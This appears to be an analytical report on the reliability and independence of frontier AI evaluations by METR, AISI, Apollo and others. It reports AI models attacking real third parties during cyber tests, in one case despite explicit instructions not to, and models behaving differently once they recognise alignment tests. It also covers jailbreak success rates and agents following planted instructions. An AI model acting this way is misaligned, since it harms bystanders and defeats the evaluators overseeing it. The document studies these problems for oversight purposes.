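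Anthropic then reran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. With clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model kept attacking in most reruns, so its earlier restraint may have been luck. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased toward finishing the task. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

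Anthropic blamed the mistake on its wish to disclose quickly, which is a reasonable excuse. But its first interpretation, that the fault lay mainly in the test setup, was also the more comfortable one for a company that sells models. Anthropic took six weeks to correct it publicly.

AISI reached a similar conclusion about its own incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the incident with simulated tools and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. When asked directly, the model usually agreed that the attack would harm a real person. AISI's agreement with Anthropic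 is some evidence for the conclusion, but the two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so it is not independent confirmation.

Outside readers can catch this kind of error without running a test. Anthropic argued in a February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. In May 2026, METR reviewed the report, along with some non-public material, and found that it did not adequately support that conclusion, though METR did not show that the risk was high.

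### When the model knows it is a test

A model that recognizes a test can mislead evaluators in either direction. It may behave better than in ordinary use if it realizes that they are checking its conduct, or worse if it realizes that its surroundings are fake and nobody can be hurt.

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60 percent of samples. Among three later Claude models, the rate was 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But the later models were also much more likely to raise the possibility that they were in an alignment test, one that checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 had raised it in only 2 percent of its runs. So Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of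 the improvement came from better behavior and how much from better detection of tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent of samples, but in 89 percent it correctly wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. The researchers consider the attacks out of bounds even in a simulation, but they do not know whether Astra would have made them in a real exercise. They dropped Astra from their reconstruction of the July incident for the same reason.

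Anthropic's own simulations gave quite different figures for some of the same models. In its version of the faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. The rates are not directly comparable, because the two groups used different scenarios and counted different actions. Still, a reader who saw only AISI's figures would think much better of Opus 5 than one who saw only Anthropic's. In Anthropic's simulations, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the 30 percent figure may overstate how often they would do so in real use.

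Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* tested three older Claude models in a simulated workplace built for AI coding agents. The models could not reliably distinguish real coding work from the same tasks run in the simulation. When asked, though, they could still tell alignment tests from ordinary use by the tasks themselves. AISI found no sabotage of safety research by any of the three, which is encouraging, but it would be more so if the models had been unable to recognize the tests.

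Evaluators can also measure how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, complains that Anthropic has hardly done so. According to the system card for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent Claude models. Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much. The complaint seems fair, though cheema could make it only because Anthropic had published the 43 percent figure.

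### How corrections come about

METR publishes its corrections so that readers can follow them. It posted both the original and updated versions of its May review, with an appendix on the differences. It also labels a newer version of its time-horizon estimates, which track the length of tasks AI models can complete on their own, as TH1.1. Version numbers help readers recognize an outdated figure quoted elsewhere, though a new version may reflect additional data or new methods as well as a corrected mistake.

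Some corrections come from the company under review. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic's comments on METR's October review led METR to improve part of its method. But a company has little reason to point out mistakes that favor it.

In August 2026, METR reported that an independent security researcher had found another of its errors, a flaw in its public transcript viewer that could have exposed unpublished test data. Some of the data came from sensitive models and should not have been in that database. METR took the system offline and paid the researcher a bounty. In a separate incident, thieves had used a stolen METR key for three weeks and run up about $600,000 worth of model use, which a developer had been providing free. METR did not notice sooner because it was accustomed to heavy use. Neither incident changed a safety finding, as far as METR has said. The first suggests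 that outsiders will look for an evaluator's faults if part of its system is open to them and there is a reward.

Evaluators have also rechecked old records. In an initial scan, METR found no evidence that agents had attacked third parties during its tests. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for behavior it might have missed. Both organizations were searching for their own possible mistakes, and Anthropic's first scan shows how such a search can fail.

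### What a clean result leaves open

Even a well-designed test, properly run and correctly read, leaves room for rare failures. Imagine that a model passes 1,000 independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* passes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians ask how high *p* could be before such a clean record became very unlikely, and usually draw the line at a chance of 5 percent:

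(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three. If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 0.3 percent.

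Irregular says its incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who ran 1,000 simulations would have about a 90 percent chance of seeing no incidents, and would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

The calculation also optimistically assumes that the tests are independent and that graders notice every failure. But four of the seven runs in Anthropic's incidents attacked the same company in the same exercise, and a thousand repetitions of a few scenarios provide much less evidence than a thousand different ones. If graders notice only half the failures, the limit doubles to 0.6 percent. And if a model behaves well because it recognizes tests, more tests of the same kind will not help.

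### Mistakes that stay hidden

The January incident went undiscovered for seven months, even though Anthropic had a complete record of the test in which it happened. If an evaluator wrongly judged a publicly released model safe, the error would be much harder to detect. Someone would have to misuse the model successfully, the victim would have to notice, and investigators would have to trace the harm to that model and then to the evaluation that cleared it.

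A dangerous model can also avoid causing accidents by chance. If a model has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious accident each year, it has a 77 percent chance of going five years without one, and evaluators who had judged it safe would appear to be right throughout that time.

Evaluators might treat a lack of known incidents as evidence of safety. In March 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That January, an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in a test that Anthropic identified only in August. METR's statement was about public use and remained true, but a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence when nobody has searched the records properly.

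A false alarm may never be discovered. If an evaluator's finding stops a release, nobody sees what the model would have done. If the developer changes the model and then releases it safely, the evaluator can say the changes worked and the developer can say they were unnecessary. If a government had barred GPT-6 Astra because of its 32 percent attack rate, it would have lost the chance to learn from real use whether Astra attacked only because it knew the targets were fake. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with medicines they wrongly refuse. A second team could retest the blocked model, or observers could watch a similar one that another company had released. Evaluators could also make numerical predictions for others to score, though real use would test them only for released models.

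## Can companies, funders or governments influence what an evaluator concludes?

An evaluator under influence tends to make mistakes in one direction, while honest mistakes can go either way. A conflict of interest gives an evaluator a reason to favor one answer. Showing that the conflict changed the answer takes further evidence, such as an altered draft, a second team that got a different result from the same material, or a pattern across many evaluations. In a Cochrane review updated in 2017, Lundh and colleagues found such a pattern in medicine, where drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favorable conclusions about a third more often than other studies did. Nobody can yet make that comparison for frontier AI, because evaluators are few and rarely examine the same question with the same evidence.

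Much of the recent argument is about METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, citing its staff's friendships with company employees, its free use of the companies' models, its donors, and Anthropic's power to dismiss it. Gyges also thinks METR, with about 35 employees, is far too small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort inside Anthropic this autumn at about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Team size is a fair concern, but it affects how much METR can see, not whether anyone influences it.

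In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) questions the independence of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that includes METR and Transluce. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman says this structure is the problem, whatever the individuals intend.

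### The rules evaluators wrote for themselves

According to Transluce's *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for outside evaluations. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, so evaluators helped write the standard that readers are meant to judge them by. Professions often write their own standards, and outsiders have good reason to read them closely.

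AEF-1 forbids the developer of the system under test from exercising "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. An evaluator can have most other conflicts and still meet the standard if it tells readers about them. It must disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, and the checklist covers specific ones, such as equity stakes and staff who also work for the developer or a direct competitor.

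AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026) is stricter in some respects. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. It also says companies should use several evaluators and let them report where they disagree. More than 100 people signed at first, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and the chief executive of Transluce, and more than 200 have now signed. The letter is not binding, but the Forum wants conditions like these to become enforceable.

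### Payment and free use of models

An evaluator that depends on fees wants repeat contracts and can guess which findings might jeopardize them, even if no client says so. Under Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo generally charges a market price. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and removes staff with a financial interest in a company from work on that company. A company therefore cannot pay Apollo for a particular answer, but Apollo may still want its repeat business.

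METR refuses cash from the companies it assesses but accepts tokens, the units in which companies measure and sell the use of their models. Gyges objects that tokens are the companies' main product and that METR's are worth millions of dollars. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners and says it uses the access and tokens they provide for "evaluations, research, and engineering". The companies are therefore supporting METR's general work as well as assessments of their own models. Thieves ran up a $600,000 bill on a key stolen from METR, which gives some idea of the scale. METR cannot pay salaries in tokens, so they give a company less influence over METR than cash would, but losing them could still disrupt much of its research.

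Even an unpaid evaluator depends on a company to choose it. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that outside assessments of AI rely on vendors the companies select. A company that wants a mild report can look for a lenient evaluator without interfering in its work. Experiments on auditor pay suggest that reports become more truthful when the client neither picks nor pays the auditor.

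Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. One of those evaluators, Accenture, has a multi-year partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to sell Claude to businesses, and about 30,000 Accenture staff are to be trained to use it. Accenture is so large that it may well still count as financially independent under Anthropic's test. But it would have trouble meeting the Forum's rule against other significant business, and its conflict on that point looks clearer than METR's.

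The best-known dispute over payment concerns FrontierMath, a test made up of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced it in November 2024, when the best models scored under 2 percent. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25 percent. Epoch acknowledged that OpenAI had supported the work only after this announcement, in a revised version of its paper. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know about this support, which became widely known in January 2025 after a complaint on LessWrong.

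Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that this was a mistake. Epoch's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see them and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train models on them. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 problems to check for such training, but it was still finishing that set in January, after OpenAI had announced its score.

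When Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent, compared with the 25 percent OpenAI had measured itself the previous December. OpenAI had used a different version of the model and an earlier set of problems, and probably more computing power, so the gap does not show that OpenAI trained on the test. Since Epoch did not produce the 25 percent figure, the gap also does not show that OpenAI's money changed a finding of Epoch's. But because OpenAI's funding and access were secret, readers lacked a reason to be careful with that figure in the weeks when it drew most attention. Epoch now discloses both alongside the benchmark.

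### The next invitation

How much the fear of losing access influences an evaluator depends on how much a harsh report would change its chance of keeping that access. If the company has to keep the evaluator for a fixed term whatever it finds, or would replace it after a year anyway, a harsh report makes no difference to its access. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them, and that Anthropic could instead have given an auditor legally enforceable oversight powers.

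AEF-1 can do little about this because it sets conditions for evaluators, and the threat comes from the company. In its letter, the Forum asks companies to protect evaluators from retaliation, including lawsuits, and calls for funding that would continue after an unflattering report. No such fund yet covers the field.

There is little evidence that fear of losing access has changed evaluators' findings. Developers have withheld models from the British AI Security Institute, but nobody has shown that they did so to punish it. Apollo complained publicly about the limits OpenAI set while its assessment there still had months to run, which suggests it was not intimidated. Nobody seems to have documented a case in which an evaluator softened a safety finding to keep its access. But if an evaluator did so, perhaps by leaving out a paragraph, outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

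Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of chatbots, offers better evidence of what happens when an evaluator depends on the companies it ranks. It shows people two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which they prefer, and turns millions of votes into scores. The scores measure what voters like, not whether a model is safe. Its operator, LMArena, needs companies to supply models, and it let them test unreleased ones privately.

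In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined about two million Arena contests and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7 percent. To see whether this data helps, they trained a model with different amounts of it. Its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent when Arena data made up 70 percent of the training mix. That test uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so it is only an indirect guide to results on the Arena.

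A company that could test variants privately and publish the best score could benefit from luck. If it tested 27 equally good variants, and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points above the true value on average. If the variants differed, the company would also learn which one voters prefer and could release that one.

LMArena replied that it publishes scores only for the models companies actually release, so nobody can report just their best private result. It said that any company could submit several variants, and that one that submits fewer is not treated unfairly. It also disputed some of the figures and called the paper's simulation of the effect flawed. The publication policy deals fairly well with lucky scores, provided the released model is scored on fresh votes. It does not remove the advantage of knowing what voters like, which is greater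 for companies that can build many variants. The critics also had an interest, as several worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

In April 2025, the dependence affected a published result. Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on LMArena, but it had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena changed its policy and said Meta should have made the difference clearer.

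### Job offers and former employers

An evaluator who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it. One who has just left a company may defend former colleagues or hold a grudge against them. In finance, researchers have found that credit rating analysts rated firms more generously before going to work for them.

Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that one member of METR's team at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Under AEF-1's checklist, evaluators only have to state whether their evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a competitor. METR correctly answered no and disclosed more than the checklist required, but another evaluator could give the same answer and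 leave out the job talks.

The assessment involved a good deal of judgment. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses of the same benchmark data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. A biased analyst could have changed the headline estimate substantially without falsifying any numbers. It is hard to say whether a job candidate would have raised or lowered it, because rapid progress attracts investors but worries regulators, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Publishing the range lets readers see how much the estimate depended on the analysts' choices. Bak-Coleman offers no evidence that the candidate altered it.

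Bak-Coleman's other cases concern past work. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on persuasion, and whom OpenAI lists as a contributor to the GPT-4o system card, later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. An economist left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but that report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the earlier job. Scientific journals routinely ask about such ties, and *PNAS*, for example, counts competing interests from the 48 months before submission. The Forum could close this gap with two more questions, one about recent work and one about pending offers.

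### Shares in a rival's evaluator

Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, according to the companies' own announcements. Goodfire might judge OpenAI too harshly because OpenAI is its investor's rival, or confidential information might reach Anthropic. These concerns are unusual because Goodfire has no obvious reason to favor the company it is assessing.

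AEF-1 bars control by the developer under test but, as Bak-Coleman notes, does not expressly bar control by a competitor. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire would have to disclose it under the standard and could then go ahead with the evaluation. The Forum's letter comes closer to a ban because under it no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, but a small investment might not count as either. Bak-Coleman concedes that it is not clear from the announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI, the company most at risk from the arrangement, accepted it.

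When the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write medical guidelines, an expert with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect. An AI evaluator could apply the same rule to former employees of AI companies, who could explain how a company's systems work but leave the conclusions to others.

### Donors with stakes in AI companies

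Donors can influence an evaluator by deciding whether to renew a grant. Gyges traces part of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient funded the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. Gyges writes that METR seems to have mostly ended its ties to Coefficient, but that it recently received $10 million from a Coefficient-funded program at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

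Gyges suspects there was an understanding that the money would end up with METR, but admits to having no proof. RAND may simply have thought METR was the best candidate in a small field. Even if Gyges is right, that would show only that Coefficient wanted METR to have money, not that it wanted a particular finding about Anthropic.

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That would remove the donors' personal gain, but a charity that holds shares in an AI company could make larger grants, including to evaluators, if the share price rose. Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 doesn't require evaluators to disclose such stakes. Adding a question about major donors' holdings would take little work, though a small nonprofit may have trouble finding out what a billionaire owns.

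### Friends, spouses and shared beliefs

People find it hard to write a damaging report about their friends, and they often trust a friend's explanation more than a stranger's. Gyges quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from Constellation, a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have to step aside.

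Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR's spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation ended. By that account, the investigator was not judging a spouse's organization, but there could still have been a conflict of interest if Christiano and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment. Curi does not report when their talks began.

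Shared beliefs could have the opposite effect to friendship, making false alarms more likely rather than false reassurance. Many people in this field, including METR staff, have links to effective altruism, a movement that has given much money and attention to the danger of AI catastrophe. A person who expects catastrophe may read an ambiguous result as a warning. Curi found that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies, and that critics have also singled out the evaluators' ties to effective altruism. The two biases may partly cancel out, but nobody can count on that.

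METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Its policy includes a test, quoted by Bak-Coleman, in which staff write down the full details of a conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself. Bak-Coleman thinks most outsiders would trust METR less, and compares the field to oil or tobacco companies whose investors fund the watchdogs. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. This would cost little compared with a frontier evaluation, and the test would be applied by reviewers who don't have friends at Anthropic.

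Gyges also accuses Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of deceiving the public by likening METR to a bank supervisor, and METR of going along with it. The essay presents no evidence of what either intended. METR has described its role more modestly than Gyges acknowledges. In an older statement, reproduced in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it said it had not intended to claim that it had audited models or provided "meaningful oversight or accountability". But that statement concerned early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, and METR's work at Anthropic now goes much further.

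According to Curi, companies answer complaints about personal ties by saying that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier companies are well suited to judging their models. They have a point, because few people know how companies train and monitor these systems, and most of them learned it by working there. Evaluators that turned away everyone with a past employer, a friend or a spouse in the industry would lose many of the people able to notice a misleading explanation. Evaluators therefore have reason to hire former employees, but the shortage of experts is a poor reason to let someone who is discussing a job with a company help write the assessment of that company.

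### METR's record with Anthropic

Several of METR's reviews were critical, which suggests that these ties did not make it lenient. In May, METR said that Anthropic's case for very low risk rested on a staff survey that provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In November, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

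METR agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. An honest evaluator might well reach that conclusion, but so might one that felt free to criticize Anthropic's reasoning and was reluctant to call its friends' models dangerous. A second evaluator with no links to Anthropic and access to the same evidence could help determine which kind of evaluator METR was. Nobody can do this from the published version, because Anthropic has redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its assessment of research speed. The known facts establish that METR has conflicts of interest, but not that any of its conclusions would have been different without them.

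### Governments with a preferred answer

Ministers and presidents can influence findings by choosing whom their institutes investigate and what they look for. In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent outside partners of the American institute new instructions that dropped references to AI safety and fairness and gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". The British government similarly steered its institute away from bias and freedom of speech.

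The clearest test of the American center's neutrality came on September 30, 2025, when it published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. The center also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones, and that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

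President Trump's AI Action Plan, published that July, had directed the center to do part of this work, a study of whether Chinese models followed Communist Party talking points. When the results came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they showed that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Eric Hartford, a developer known for releasing models that don't refuse requests, called the report a political attack on open research. He said it had found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's models and had treated ordinary weaknesses as a national threat.

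The main security finding holds up reasonably well. In January 2025, researchers at Cisco, which sells AI security products, and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and it blocked none. But in the same tests, the attacks succeeded 96 percent of the time against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, compared with 26 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview. How bad DeepSeek looks therefore depends a good deal on which American models it is compared with. The center included one American open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, so it was not comparing open Chinese models only with closed American ones. However, all four of its American models came from companies with which it had testing agreements.

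The center's choice of questions is harder to defend as neutral. It tested for Chinese propaganda but not for American political narratives. The price comparison had little to do with security, though it fit the center's other job of promoting American industry. So there is good evidence that politics shaped what the center examined and how the secretary presented it, but none that an official changed a score. The center has no legal protection against an order to change one. Others can at least check this evaluation, because anyone can download DeepSeek's models and compare them with a different set of rivals.

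## How can outsiders check a judgment made by a few people on secret evidence?

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of Anthropic that estimated how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. This matters because if a company's models help build their successors, outsiders may have less time to find each model's faults. The assessment is much harder to check than the American center's report on DeepSeek's downloadable models, because a few people made the estimate and the public cannot see most of their best evidence.

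### How METR reached its estimate

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic for their scores.

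METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on tasks with clear goals and gradable results about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3.

Part of such a judgment rests on measurement. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and METR found that scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give a wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa notes that most of them fit the data about equally well. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists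 these limitations and still considers the central finding significant.

METR's staff then weighed the benchmark figure against evidence that could not be reduced to one number. Most of them settled on about two. They also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. In interviews, one Anthropic researcher said colleagues now tried far more ideas because AI saved them a day or two of setup on each experiment, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, so METR had no company figure to adopt or dispute.

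### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR disclosed this and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (gains from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

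Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot judge how well it supports the conclusions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team with the same documents might have reached a different figure. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". It also noted that it could lose access to companies if it criticized redactions.

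METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic withdrew the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. Even an unredacted copy of the report would therefore contain no finding on this question.

Redactions mattered less in METR's spring report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is probably because the report dealt with the risk of AI agents escaping control inside the companies, whereas the November assessment dealt with how a company improves its models, which competitors most want to know.

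A reader can check some of METR's conclusions better than others:

| METR's conclusion | Main evidence | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the index are rising about 1.9 times as fast as before | Benchmark scores of public and unreleased models | Retest public models and dispute the trend line, but trust Anthropic for the other scores |
| Faster growth in computing power did not cause this | Anthropic's internal data | Trust METR's reading of the data |
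| AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration | Interviews, redacted measures and staff judgment | Trust METR |
| No obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration | Analysis that Anthropic redacted | Trust METR |
| Catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low | Anthropic's private risk report and other internal data | Compare with tests of released models, but otherwise trust METR |

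The scores of unreleased models strongly influence judgments about the pace of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of Anthropic's internal models count against that reading, but nobody outside the company can reproduce them. Outsiders can partly check such judgments using public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present METR's evidence from public models, which other groups can test themselves. They warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, so repeating the tests may be less conclusive than it once would have been.

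### What others built on the estimate

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's figures to estimate that AI alone was multiplying Anthropic's pace by 1.7, which is 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8). If METR's staff had guessed 40 percent instead of 80, the estimate would have been about 1.3 (2^0.4). Lifland and colleagues now all expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

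Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, drew a further inference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Better methods and more computing power both contribute to progress, so if computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model where experiments and labor matter equally, the speed-up in labor must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this figure to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find.

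Squaring also magnifies any error in METR's starting figure. Cotra finds some support in polls in which Anthropic staff said AI made them about 12 times faster, but staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

### "Less than two" and "roughly two"

METR's access did reveal a difference between what Anthropic believed and what it told the public. The company's August risk report said that AI was making research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the private version, in which, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's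 leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

A gap of 0.03 is too small to be meaningful in such a rough estimate, but it determined whether the company appeared to be above or below two, the figure in Anthropic's own safety policy. Cotra explains that the company meets its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if it observes or expects capabilities to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause.

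In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. METR's findings may have hastened the announcement, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares, and its lawyers may have worried about leaving something out of the filing.

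METR had caught a smaller mistake in Anthropic's February report, which counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarizing a staff survey. The report also relied heavily on unpublished internal evidence, and METR said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate. Unless a reviewer considers that question, readers cannot tell whether a company left evidence out to protect a secret or to hide a weak argument.

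### The case for secrecy

Some evidence is dangerous to publish. A full record of how a model passed a test on biological weapons could help someone make such a weapon. A government that tests models for hacking ability may not want foreign intelligence services to learn what it found.

White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote to a House of Commons committee on December 4 that the company removed the information because it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. Withholding it could also serve safety, since publishing methods for speeding up research would work against the industry slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive had called for in September. But a company that cared only about its lead would remove the same passages, so outsiders cannot tell from the redactions whether competition or safety mattered more.

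Redactions can also be defended on practical grounds, because an evaluator that insisted on publishing everything might see much less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if there would otherwise have been no report.

White accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. White was writing to refuse a request for the full report from Liam Byrne, the committee's chair. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material, but does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee that would read it in private.

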